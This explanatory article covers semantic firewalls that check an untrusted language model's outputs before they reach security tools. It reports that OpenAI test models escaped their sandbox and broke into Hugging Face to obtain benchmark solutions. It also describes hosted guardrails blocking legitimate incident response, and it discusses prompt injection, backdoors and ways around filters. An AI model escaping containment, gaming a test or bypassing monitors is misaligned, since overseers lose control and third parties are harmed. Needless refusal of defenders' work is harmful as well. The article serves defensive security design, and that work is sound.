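# Semantic firewalls between an untrusted language model and security tools

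## Why a security team would filter a model it does not trust

A semantic firewall is a filter between a language model and the systems its output could affect. It allows, changes or blocks each output based on what the output means or would do, as well as its format. In computer security, the filter would protect an organisation's security tools, which store security records, detect attacks and carry out responses. The operators treat the model as untrusted and check all its output, which may be wrong, manipulated or deliberately harmful. Semantic firewalls are still more of a proposal than an established class of product, although vendors already sell several things under similar names.

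Events in the summer of 2026 gave security teams a practical reason to consider using a language model they do not trust, although doing so seems at odds with their job of keeping intruders out.

### From alert to response

Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Suppose an employee's laptop starts a program that copies saved passwords. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers, records the program and sends the record to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, where the organisation collects and searches its logs. A rule in the SIEM matches the record with a login to the employee's account from an unfamiliar country ten minutes earlier, and raises an alert. An analyst opens the alert, looks for the same program on other machines and decides the attack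 is real. The analyst then starts a prepared sequence in a third system, for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). The sequence directs the EDR software to cut the laptop off from the network, disables the employee's account and opens a ticket.

Much of the work in this chain is reading, and security teams now use language models for it. A model can sort alerts, summarise records, write search queries and recommend a response. If its operators also let it make tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as searching logs or isolating a computer, it can carry out the response too. An error in the model's output then leads to a wrong action. The model might cut off the payroll server instead of the laptop, or close the alert as harmless, so that nobody investigates further until the stolen passwords appear elsewhere.

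### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, was using a language model to sort its alerts when an intruder broke into its production systems in July 2026. That sorting revealed the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The intruder, an AI agent system, entered through a malicious dataset and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, carrying out many thousands of separate actions from short-lived computing environments. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models.

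The staff needed to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to learn what it had done. They first sent the material to leading commercial models hosted by their developers, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Guardrails are controls outside a model's training that restrict its inputs or outputs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the company wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

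The staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Beijing company Z.ai had released it only a month before, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Running on Hugging Face's own machines, agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, extracted the technical traces that identify the attack, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimated that the agents did days of work in hours, but it ran no comparison to check this. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company's environment, a benefit that is easier to confirm.

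Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, which had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the classifiers that restrain its public products. The models got out of their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. In a later technical report, OpenAI dated the compromise to July 11 to 13 and said it had detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying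 to break things".

The attacking models ran with their safeguards deliberately lowered, while the defenders faced safeguards at full strength. The programmer Simon Willison found this infuriating. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argued that limits meant to make people safer may be doing the opposite, since further training can probably remove any restrictions in open-weight models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious material. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business depends on open models. The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

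Hosted models need not refuse every defender, either. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to which other defenders can apply. But a team needs that access before an attack, and the provider decides who gets it. Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with an open model by the time the two companies' teams made contact.

### The "safety penalty" and what replaces the provider

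Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, drew a general argument from the incident. It uses "safety penalty" for the friction when guardrails built to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. If a model declines to untangle a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand while the attack continues. Attackers can avoid this penalty by choosing a model that does not refuse or by stripping the safety training out of one that does. Talos adds that the newest hosted models have tighter guardrails as their hacking skills grow, while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. On this view, defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a better model in exchange.

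As a remedy, Talos proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. A team can run a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and needs scarce specialists. It can rent managed machines that run a model of its choice without refusals added by the host, though dedicated capacity is often in short supply. It can also keep a hosted model for daily work and install a gateway that sends refused requests to a smaller local model. Talos also suggests a model funded and governed jointly by a whole industry, but concedes that the members would have to agree on its rules.

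The evidence for this is thin. Talos relies on one incident and gives no refusal rates, though it advises security teams to measure their own. Published measurements of blocked security work exist, but they vary considerably. Talos also writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention any such delay. Even so, a SOC that relies on a hosted model may find it unavailable during the incident it was needed for, and running a model on its own machines removes that risk.

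A security operations centre (SOC) that downloads a model's weights and runs the model itself also has no outside classifier checking the output and no provider's abuse team watching for odd behaviour. It also has good reason to pick a model that rarely refuses, so it cannot count on the model to decline a destructive request. Talos accepts that guardrails can be welcome for keeping agents in check, and it wants organisations to keep "safeguards" that they control themselves.

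The guardrails that blocked Hugging Face existed to protect the public from the person using the model. A SOC with an untrusted model has to protect its own systems from the model, and a remote provider was never well placed to judge whether a particular company should take a particular computer offline. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a self-hosted model vetted before an incident, while a semantic firewall would examine each of the model's outputs as it arrives.

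On the night of the stolen passwords, a tool call to isolate the accounts laptop would differ from one to isolate the payroll server only in the machine's name. Both calls would be well formed and name a real machine, so a format check would pass both. To tell them apart, a filter needs to know what each machine does and what the evidence shows about it. A semantic firewall's definition of "meaning" therefore has to include the consequences of a call.

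### Where the idea came from

An ordinary network firewall allows or blocks traffic based on its address and port, the numbered channel that a type of traffic uses. This fails when an attack arrives through a port that has to stay open. A company with a public website must accept web traffic, so web application firewalls began to inspect the contents of web requests for patterns typical of known attacks. Pattern matching is less effective with language models, because a person can word the same request in countless ways.

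Firewall products for language models try to inspect the meaning of the text. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps, August 2025) describes Cloudflare's version, which checks what users send to a model. d-Matrix's *LLM Network Firewall Whitepaper* (2026) keeps the existing pattern-matching firewall as the first line of defense and adds a meaning-level inspector for cases that patterns cannot settle. *LLM Firewall Using Validator Agent for Prevention Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Podpora, Baranowski and colleagues, 2025) puts the check on the output, "where a successful attack becomes more obvious". In that system, built for energy auditing, one model drafts an answer and another examines it before the user sees it. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) proposes combining network controls and meaning-level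 filtering at a single enforcement point. Much of this work concerns chatbots, where the harm comes from what a person reads or from leaked data, whereas in a SOC the output may be a command to another machine.

The phrase "semantic firewall" is in current use. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Abstract to Artifact*, for example, applies it to NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. *Self-Deception* (2023) had earlier defined it formally for language models. An administrator writes a description R of forbidden content and sets a threshold T, and the firewall blocks a prompt P whenever SEMANTIC(R, P) > T, where SEMANTIC measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Similarity is a poor way to judge commands involving the payroll server, because the good command and the disastrous one are nearly the same text.

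The term "semantic firewall" is older than any of these systems. *Towards a Semantic Web Security Infrastructure*, a 2004 paper by Ashri, Payne and colleagues, proposed a device "termed a Semantic Firewall". This early use of the term, possibly the first, had nothing to do with language models. The University of Southampton dates the project from September 9, 2003 to March 1, 2006, and its *Semantic Firewall* page lists EPSRC, a British public research funder, as the backer. The researchers worked on Grid computing, in which organisations share data and processing power. In their example, a client wants one organisation to run a calculation on data held by another, and the two organisations have never dealt with each other. A conventional firewall can only open or close the port. The Southampton device would use formal, machine-readable descriptions to determine whether each exchange was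 expected, given the purpose of the work and the steps already taken.

In the project's closing paper, *Semantic Security in Service Oriented Environments* (2006), Surridge, Taylor and colleagues wrote that the device "is not actually a firewall in the traditional sense", because it had to work inside the organisation's systems rather than at the perimeter. The researchers kept complex reasoning about meaning out of its access decisions, since that would have slowed every response. They had also considered having it decide whether to grant access by reading the content of messages, but this turned out to be "relatively useless". Whether a request was acceptable depended on the state of the application behind it (whether a manager had opened a billing account, for example), and the messages alone did not reveal that state. So the protected services reported changes of state to the firewall,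 which applied rules prepared for each state. A filter that reads only a model's words faces much the same difficulty, as in the payroll server example.

### Error, manipulation and planted behaviour

A model can produce a harmful output by mistake. It might misread a time zone, invent a file name, or take a test server for the real one. Even a model that misjudged only one event in a hundred would get about 170 wrong in a log the size of Hugging Face's.

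An attacker can manipulate the model through the evidence it reads, because attackers write part of what security logs contain. The model reads the names of malicious files, the text of phishing emails and the commands intruders type. Prompt injection is text placed in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Podpora and colleagues call it indirect when the text arrives through outside content, such as a document or an email, rather than from the user. Evidence can also mislead without containing instructions. The decoy activity in Hugging Face's log, for example, could have misled a human analyst too.

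A model's weights may also contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary use does not reveal it. The concern predates modern machine learning. Anderson (1972) warned the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* about a "trap door" that a programmer could leave in software for an accomplice to activate with a unique string of characters. Researchers have built models with backdoors, but nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that GLM-5.2 contains one.

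All of these causes can lead to the same tool call, such as one that closes a genuine alert as harmless. A filter that correctly judges the effect of the call can stop it without knowing why the model made it. However, the cause affects how far a team can rely on the filter. Accidental errors are scattered across a model's work, and a second model will often not repeat them. Hostile evidence may mislead both models if both read it. If an adversary chooses when the failure happens, a good average record on ordinary alerts provides little assurance.

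### A standard from 1972

Anderson's study also offers a way to judge the proposal. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some user would write programs to attack it. The first volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) recommended a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Because security depends on this check, the program does not have to be trusted. A SOC would like to put an untrusted model in roughly the same position.

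The study set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some program can skip the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson equates this with being able to prove it correct.

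Commercial systems of the day fell short. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. Most of it ran with memory checks suspended, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify.

For a semantic firewall, constant invocation means that the model can reach the security tools only through the filter. A stored password that gives the model direct access to the EDR system would bypass the filter, and so would an analyst who pastes the model's suggested command into a console. Tamper-proofing has to cover the filter's data as well as its code. If the filter looks up which machine runs payroll in an inventory that the model can edit, the model can change the filter's decisions.

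The hardest requirement to meet is that the filter be small enough to verify. A fixed check, such as an allowlist of machines the model may isolate, is a test in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, and it can be short enough to verify. A guard model, which is a second model that judges the first one's output, may have billions of parameters, and nobody can yet verify a model like that completely. Anderson's monitor could be small because it looked up permissions that someone had already decided. A semantic firewall also has to judge whether a permitted action is sensible in the circumstances, and the components best at judging this are the hardest to verify.

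Without that proof, the evidence for a filter has to come from testing. When Anderson wrote, the Air Force already used "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to expose their flaws. Anderson warned that fixing the flaws a team found did not ensure that none remained, and that if a team failed to get in, the only safe conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. Published results for filters on language models have the same limit, because a low attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim) describes only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

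## What the filter would have to inspect

Before testing a filter, someone has to decide which outputs are harmful. For a security model, that depends on which tool receives the output. A command that is harmless when quoted in an incident report might delete evidence when sent to a server.

### One alert, four outputs

Suppose a company's web application firewall raises an alert at 02:14 about attempted SQL injection against the customer portal. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form on the website, hoping the site will pass them to its database. The portal reads the database through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The firewall blocked 211 suspicious requests from one address but let one more through. The database sent back an unusually large reply to that request, so the attacker probably has customer records.

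The SOC's model investigates the alert and produces four outputs:

- a summary for the analyst, stating that the firewall blocked the attack, that no data left the company and that the severity is low
- a SIEM query for everything the service account did between 03:00 and 06:00
- a rule suppressing alerts about large database reads by the service account, because its nightly reports cause false alarms
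- a request for the EDR software to isolate the database server as a precaution

All four are well formed and sound reasonable. The first three are wrong, and the fourth may be right for a reason that contradicts the summary.

An analyst with a long queue may close the case based on the summary. If the model also fills in a severity field, a SOAR playbook might close the case before anyone reads the summary. The summary's main fault is that it omits the one request that got through. A filter could confirm that the firewall blocked 211 requests and still miss this omission, unless it also checked the parts of the log that the model left out.

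The SIEM runs the query and returns matching records. The filter would have to inspect such queries, although a team might let them through because they only read data. This one covers the wrong hours because the model took the time from a log kept in British summer time, while the SIEM runs on UTC, an hour behind. The search therefore starts 46 minutes after the alert and finds only routine activity, which seems to confirm the summary. A badly written query can also slow the SIEM for other users or return staff records unrelated to the attack.

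The SIEM applies the suppression rule to every new event until somebody removes it, so the attacker could keep copying records through the service account without raising that alert again. The model's reason for the rule, that the nightly reports cause false alarms, is true.

The EDR software carries out the isolation request at once, cutting the database server off from the network. If the warehouse uses the same database, orders stop going out. That outage would be needless if the firewall had blocked everything, but it might be worthwhile if it stopped a theft in progress. The request also conflicts with the model's own summary, since a failed, low-severity attack hardly justifies cutting off a database. A filter could detect the contradiction by comparing the two, but it would need the log to determine which was correct.

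| Output | Questions for the filter |
|---|---|
| Summary | Does each statement match a record? Does any record the model left out contradict it? Did the model receive the whole log? Will other software act on the severity rating? |
| SIEM query | Does the period cover the attack by the SIEM's own clock? Does the SIEM hold the database's logs for that period? Would an empty result mean that nothing happened? Does the task justify access to these records? |
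| Suppression rule | Which past alerts would the rule have hidden? Could an attacker be using the account? Would a rule limited to the hours of the nightly reports do? When does it expire? |
| Isolation request | Is this the server in the alert? What else depends on it? Is the evidence strong enough to justify an outage? Who has to approve it? How quickly can staff reverse it? |

### What the text leaves out

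The filter can answer few of these questions from the output alone. It needs the source evidence to check the summary, and it needs the task to determine whether the output is appropriate. For example, an isolation request is out of place if the analyst asked only for a summary.

The filter also needs to inspect the current permissions and system state. The model's account may have permission to isolate servers, but that permission was probably granted for normal conditions. If the standby database is down for maintenance, isolating the main one leaves no standby to take over.

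The filter would also have to inspect the model's earlier actions. Isolating one laptop is routine, but isolating 200 in an hour amounts to shutting down the office. The suppression rule looks more serious if the model has just given the same service account access to another database. A filter that judges each output separately would miss both patterns.

A filter with access to the logs, the inventory and the history of the case is a larger and more valuable target than one that reads only text. It is also harder to verify, and verifiability was Anderson's third requirement.

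### Indicators, rules, scripts and settings

A security model also produces indicators, which are traces of an attack such as internet addresses and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). Firewalls and EDR software load indicators into blocklists and stop whatever matches. A hash with one wrong character is useless, and the correct hash of a harmless system file could disable that file on every computer in the company. If the customer portal sits behind a delivery network that relays its traffic, the log may list the network's address as the source of the attack, and blocking that address would shut out every customer. The filter has to establish that the indicator appears in the evidence, belongs to the attacker and is not something anyone else depends on.

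A detection rule, the reverse of a suppression rule, makes the SIEM or EDR software raise an alert when a new event matches it. A rule that is too narrow misses attacks without anyone noticing. One that looks for the word "select", a common database command, is too broad, because it would also fire whenever a customer selected a delivery date. Reading the rule gives only a rough idea of how it will behave. Running it over stored logs from known attacks and ordinary days is a better check, but the filter needs those logs, and someone must have labelled the attacks in them.

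Scripts are harder to judge because their effect depends on where they run. A script runs with the permissions of the account that starts it. A clean-up script that deletes everything in the folder named by a setting can delete the contents of the wrong folder if that setting is blank. To judge the script, the filter needs to know the machine, the account, the current settings and the contents of anything the script downloads.

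A configuration change persists in the system that receives it. A bad change can open a port to the internet or switch off the logging that would have revealed the mistake. The filter must compare the change with the existing configuration. Many network firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a rule that has no effect at the bottom of the list can expose a server if it is placed at the top.

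Links and markup can cause harm, even though they seem the least dangerous because they look like part of the text. The analyst reads the summary in a browser, a chat program or a terminal, and each of these acts on some of the characters it receives. A browser may run code hidden in a ticket. A chat program may fetch an image as soon as the message appears, and if the image's address contains case data, that data goes to whoever runs the server. The filter's rules therefore have to account for which program will display the text and what that program does automatically.

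### OWASP's advice on model output

The most widely used guidance on these problems comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers model output that an application passes to other components without enough checking. Anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence its output, so passing that output on unchecked is like giving that person indirect access to those components. OWASP's first recommendation is to "treat the model as any other user" and validate what it sends.

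The other measures depend on where the output goes. An application should encode text for a web page so that the browser displays it instead of running it. It should pass values to a database through parameterised queries, which keep them separate from the command. OWASP also recommends limiting what a web page may load, and logging the model's outputs so that staff can look for unusual patterns.

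Most of these measures stop text from turning into a command, so they help much less when the output is meant to be a command, as it often is in a SOC. In one OWASP scenario, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the model writes it. Parameterised queries do not help because the command itself is dangerous. OWASP notes that the tables will be deleted unless the query is scrutinised, but the entry gives little guidance on how to do that. Encoding and parameterisation would also let through all four outputs from the SQL injection alert.

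In OWASP's next edition, dated August 3, 2026, improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the last on the list (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the changes, the entry now also covers terminals that act on hidden control characters and programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output links to. Invicti attributes the lower rank to the other risks becoming more urgent. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents, so it is a poor guide to how often output handling fails in practice.

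Two other entries matter more for a security model. "Excessive agency", where a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its work requires, rose from sixth place to third. "Misinformation" rose from ninth to seventh. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and Invicti quotes OWASP's explanation that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when a model's output drives a tool call. The low-severity summary is an error of this kind, and a model could make it even if no attacker had tampered with the model.

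The new edition's advice is also closer to what a semantic firewall would do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells developers to assume attackers will eventually get past a model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. For misinformation, OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents.

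### Valid calls that break a tool's rules

OWASP's advice leaves open whether tools check what models send them. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. An MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts and their types.

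A tool's schema may require only a piece of text, while its description says the text must name a file inside a particular workspace. If the model names a file somewhere else, the call still fits the schema, and a tool that doesn't check the location opens the file and reports success. Ananto and colleagues call this a semantic security bug, meaning that the call fits the tool's schema but the tool breaks a security rule that its documentation implies. The same could happen with the SQL injection alert. If the isolation tool's description limits it to staff laptops but its schema accepts any machine name, the tool has a semantic security bug if it accepts a request to isolate the database server and carries it out.

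Ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs because nothing crashes. The researchers built a program, also called ToFu, that derives its tests from the descriptions. A language model reads each description, decides which of 74 prepared checks apply to the tool, and writes some starting inputs. ToFu then spends 60 seconds sending the tool hostile variations that still fit the schema, a technique called fuzzing. The language model has no part in the verdict. For Python tools, ordinary code watches which files the tool opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. For all tools, the code also looks for cases where the tool reports success on an input it should have rejected.

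The team began with 13,875 records of MCP projects and narrowed them to 273 open-source servers that it could run properly. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, discarded 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs affecting 343 tools. Of the 273 servers, 118 (43%) had at least one bug.

Many of the bugs were fairly minor. In 115 cases, the tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, which matters only if a browser or similar program shows it. Another 64 let a call reach files outside the permitted folder, and 58 let a caller write misleading entries into a log. Misleading log entries are more troubling in a SOC, where a model may later read the log as evidence. Only three bugs let a caller run operating-system commands, but four servers damaged the test machine during the experiment, including one that deleted files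 outside its workspace and one that closed other programs' terminal sessions.

The 43% figure is weak evidence about commercial security tools. Most of the servers that dropped out late in the selection needed a password or an outside service, or crashed on starting. A connector to a SIEM or EDR system normally needs a login, so the sample probably contains few of them. The 273 servers listed 3,405 tools in total, but only about 1,500 ran in each of the three full repeat tests. ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it cannot find harm that builds up over several valid calls, such as a suppression rule followed by a theft.

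The experiments are more useful as evidence about what a filter has to know. When the researchers applied all 74 checks to every tool, regardless of its description, the number of reports more than doubled. They labelled the extra reports by hand, and over 90% of those on tools that only this version had flagged were false. When they kept only the 11 checks that always run, ToFu found no unauthorised file access, compared with about 100 suspected cases in the full version. So matching the checks to the meaning of each argument reduced false alarms and caught bugs that the generic checks missed. However, it also missed 13 real bugs that the version with every check switched on found.

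Without monitoring what the tools did, the researchers found 107 suspected bugs in the Python servers instead of 169, although they did not review these figures by hand. A filter that inspects a request before it runs also can't observe what the tools do. For example, a file path can appear to stay inside the workspace while a link on the disk leads somewhere else, and the filter can't detect this without checking the disk.

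Some tools have descriptions that set no limits for a call to violate. One MCP server in the study runs AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac computers, and ToFu made more than 2,000 successful calls to it without raising an alert. A rival testing program sent the same tool a script that read a system file and counted this as a successful attack. Ananto and colleagues disagreed, since the tool's purpose is to run scripts. Both views are defensible, but a SOC still has to decide which scripts to allow. Many EDR products can run scripts on the computers they monitor, and the description of such a function permits almost anything, so the limits have to come from the task.

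The researchers conclude that each tool should enforce the rules in its own description and never assume that the model has made the arguments safe. In all six agent frameworks they tried, a model that repeated an attacker's text could trigger a real tool call. A SOC often cannot rewrite a vendor's tools, but a filter in front of them could enforce some of the missing rules. This works only if the descriptions are accurate, and the researchers warn that some exaggerate or conceal what the tool does.

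### More authority, more inspection

Answering every question in the table for every output would be slow, and many outputs do not justify the effort. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has proposed six provisional levels of autonomy, D0 to D5, which a team could use to decide how much checking a model needs as its authority grows. The levels come from a draft guide written with AI assistance, not a standard.

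However the levels are defined, the filter for the SQL injection alert could need more checks as the model gains autonomy. If the model only writes summaries for an analyst who has the log open, the filter can concentrate on unsupported claims and missing evidence. Once the model runs its own searches, the filter also has to check the time window and whether the model should see the records. If the model may propose suppression rules or isolations, the person approving them needs more than the proposal, so the filter could add a list of the alerts the rule would have hidden last month, or of the systems that depend on the database. When the model acts alone, nobody will notice a missing answer, so the filter should block any action whose consequences it cannot establish.

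A single level of authority for the whole model would be crude. A team might reasonably require approval for every server and every suppression rule but let the model isolate staff laptops by itself, since reconnecting a laptop takes minutes. The formal level can also understate a model's authority. A model that is only allowed to write summaries is in effect closing cases if a SOAR sequence acts on its severity ratings. Similarly, a model that needs approval has more authority than its level suggests when a tired analyst approves forty requests in a row.

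The draft also warns that confident errors can do more harm than refusals. When hosted models refused to examine Hugging Face's log, the staff knew immediately and found another model. A confident but false summary stating that the firewall blocked the attack gives no such signal, and the attacker may keep access to the database until something else reveals the theft. The filter should therefore show its uncertainty. If it cannot determine whether an attacker is using the service account, it can hold the suppression rule and show the analyst which records are missing, which would take a few minutes of the analyst's time.

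## Where the filter sits and what fixed rules can check

A filter can hold back the suppression rule only if the rule has to pass through it on the way to the SIEM. That depends on where the team puts the filter and on what else the model can reach.

### Three positions

*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, the January 2026 proposal for a single enforcement point, describes three places to put the filter. It can be a reverse proxy, a server that receives everything sent to an application before the application does. It can be a gateway between the application and the models and tools the application uses. Or it can be a sidecar, a small program that runs beside one service and handles its traffic, so each service needs its own.

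A reverse proxy in front of the SOC's chat application would inspect the summary of the SQL injection alert on its way to the analyst, but it would miss the isolation request if the application's server sent it directly to the EDR software. A gateway in front of the tools would receive the search, the suppression rule and the isolation request, and could compare them. A sidecar beside the EDR software would catch every isolation request, including any sent by a forgotten route, but it would have no record of the suppression rule unless the sidecars shared their records. For a model that acts through tools, the gateway is the natural choice, and sidecars are a useful second check in front of the most dangerous tools.

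### Closing the other routes

Wherever the filter sits, it has to meet Anderson's first requirement, that nothing can skip the check. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy for MCP tool calls and claims that it meets this requirement, assuming the proxy is the only path to the tools. The team that installs such a proxy has to ensure this, above all by keeping the tools' passwords away from the model.

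GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a design in detail for agents that work on code repositories. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse its permitted channels. The agent runs in an isolated container that holds no passwords or access tokens. Its internet traffic goes through a firewall, and its tool calls go through a gateway that alone holds the tools' credentials. Its requests to the language model go through a proxy, which adds the provider's key. The agent can read the repository but cannot change it. It records the changes it wants, and after it exits, a separate job with write access checks them and carries out those that pass.

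GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) turns this into formal requirements. The agent and the privileged job may communicate only through stored files, which leave a record, and any invalid request or error must end in rejection. A SOC that adopted the second rule would also need a manual way to isolate machines, because a crashed filter could otherwise keep an infected laptop online until someone restarted the filter.

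The arrangement has a drawback for coding agents, which need compilers and other programs from the host machine. GitHub therefore gives them a read-only view of the host's files and hides selected folders. A SOC model needs less access to the host, but its output could bypass the filter through less obvious routes, such as a shared folder from which the SOAR system collects scripts, or a ticket field that starts a playbook.

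A gateway also checks only the actions that the agent declares. If it approves a script that then opens its own network connection, that connection goes unchecked. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor on the host machine, where all input and output has to pass, whichever program produces it. The design also tells the agent whenever the monitor refuses an action. Without that notice, a SOC's model might write in its next summary that the database server was isolated when the monitor had blocked the isolation.

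### The Generative Application Firewall

The January proposal gives its firewall five layers:

- The network layer limits the number of requests and blocks known bad addresses.
- The access layer establishes who is asking and which tools that person or agent may use.
- The syntactic layer checks formats, including the schemas of tool calls, and looks for dangerous code and encodings.
- The semantic layer looks for harmful meaning in a single message.
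- The context layer looks for harm that builds up over a conversation or a series of tool calls.

Fixed rules can perform most of the checks in the network, access and syntactic layers. The semantic layer relies on classifiers or patterns, and the context layer often needs another language model to read the history. The proposal describes the context layer as the most difficult part of the design. Most of the faults in the four outputs would have to be caught there, because each output looks reasonable by itself.

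The firewall handles requests in a loop of four phases. During admission, it checks identity, request limits, basic syntax and tool permissions before the model or a tool runs. During generation, it forwards the request and monitors the output as it appears. If the output breaks a rule, the intervention phase begins. In the post-action phase, the firewall logs what happened and updates its record of the conversation for the next request.

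The firewall can block a request or cut off an answer partway through. It can also redact part of the output, redirect the user to a safe reply or a different procedure, or alert staff and let the output through.

These choices suit text better than commands. A summary remains useful after the firewall redacts a customer's phone number, but removing the expiry date from a suppression rule makes the rule permanent. Redirecting a doubtful isolation request to an analyst makes sense, but an alert sent after the isolation comes too late to prevent the outage. Checking output as it appears can also let part of a harmful response through. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, notes that a thorough filter often needs the whole response first. Tool calls are short, so a gateway can wait for the complete call before checking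 it.

Seven employees of NeuralTrust, a company that sells an AI gateway, wrote the proposal, although eight outside experts have endorsed it. The proposal suggests rating products with one star per layer and testing them for missed attacks, false blocks and added delay. It contains no results from such tests, and so no evidence that a firewall with all five layers would stop more attacks than a simpler one.

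### Fixed checks, from parsing to a trial run

A team can build the more verifiable part of a filter from fixed checks, which work best in a certain order.

The filter first parses the model's output using the grammar of the tool that will receive it. It rejects any SIEM query that does not parse. If a query parses, the filter should rebuild it from the parsed form and send that version, so that the tool is less likely to interpret it differently than the filter did.

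The filter then checks the output against a schema, which for a suppression rule might require an alert type, an account, a start time and an expiry date. FINOS recommends checking formats partly because an unexpected one, such as a reply in the wrong language, can be a sign of manipulation.

An allowlist then restricts the values, such as which tools the model may call and which machines it may isolate. It is safer than a blocklist because a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate action instead of allowing a harmful one. GitHub also takes some choices away from the agent. By default, the event that started the run determines which item the agent may change, though the workflow's author can override this. A SOC could similarly take the server's name from the alert, so the model couldn't name the payroll server by mistake.

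Value ranges limit numbers and dates. A team might require every suppression rule to expire within seven days, or allow at most ten isolations an hour. The hourly limit would have stopped the model from cutting off 200 laptops. One of GitHub's examples limits an agent to three requests to change code per run. A range can also depend on facts about the world. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that maintain industrial machinery, compares each value with a physical model of the machine and rejects values the machine could not have produced. Security data rarely follows physical laws as closely, but a filter could still reject a claim that someone copied a file at 02:14 from a computer that had been off since midnight.

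The tool's own permissions back up all of these checks. If the model's searches run under a read-only SIEM account, a deletion command that gets past the filter will still fail. A read-only account still allows slow or intrusive queries, though.

The last fixed check is a trial run. The filter can first run a query on a few minutes of logs to measure how long it takes and how much it returns. It can also run a detection rule on stored attacks and a suppression rule on last month's alerts. GitHub has a similar "staged mode", which simulates an agent's changes and shows the result.

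These checks stop many more harmful calls when a team writes them carefully. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four sets of checks on 33 variants of harmful tool calls, all of which worked in their test environment. Many disguised a forbidden file location, recipient or setting. An allowlist of tools alone let through 27 of the 33. Simple checks on the arguments let through 18, and a more careful version of the same checks let through six. One got past the strictest set, which gave the model only the permissions that the user's current task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

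In the simulations, the simple and careful versions performed equally well against attackers who did not vary their arguments. A team that tests its filter only with standard attacks could therefore fail to notice that its checks are poor.

Fixed checks can help with ordinary work too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few short tests of tool arguments and database contents raised the share of tasks an agent completed. The tests stopped mistakes that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

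### A valid rule that hides an attack

The model's original suppression rule applied at all hours until somebody removed it. Suppose the nightly reports that cause the false alarms run between 02:00 and 03:00, and the team has asked the model to keep its rules narrow. The new version applies only during that hour and expires after seven days.

The rule parses and has every field the schema requires. The allowlist includes this alert type and this account because the team already knew about the false alarms. The expiry date is within range, and the model has permission to propose suppression rules.

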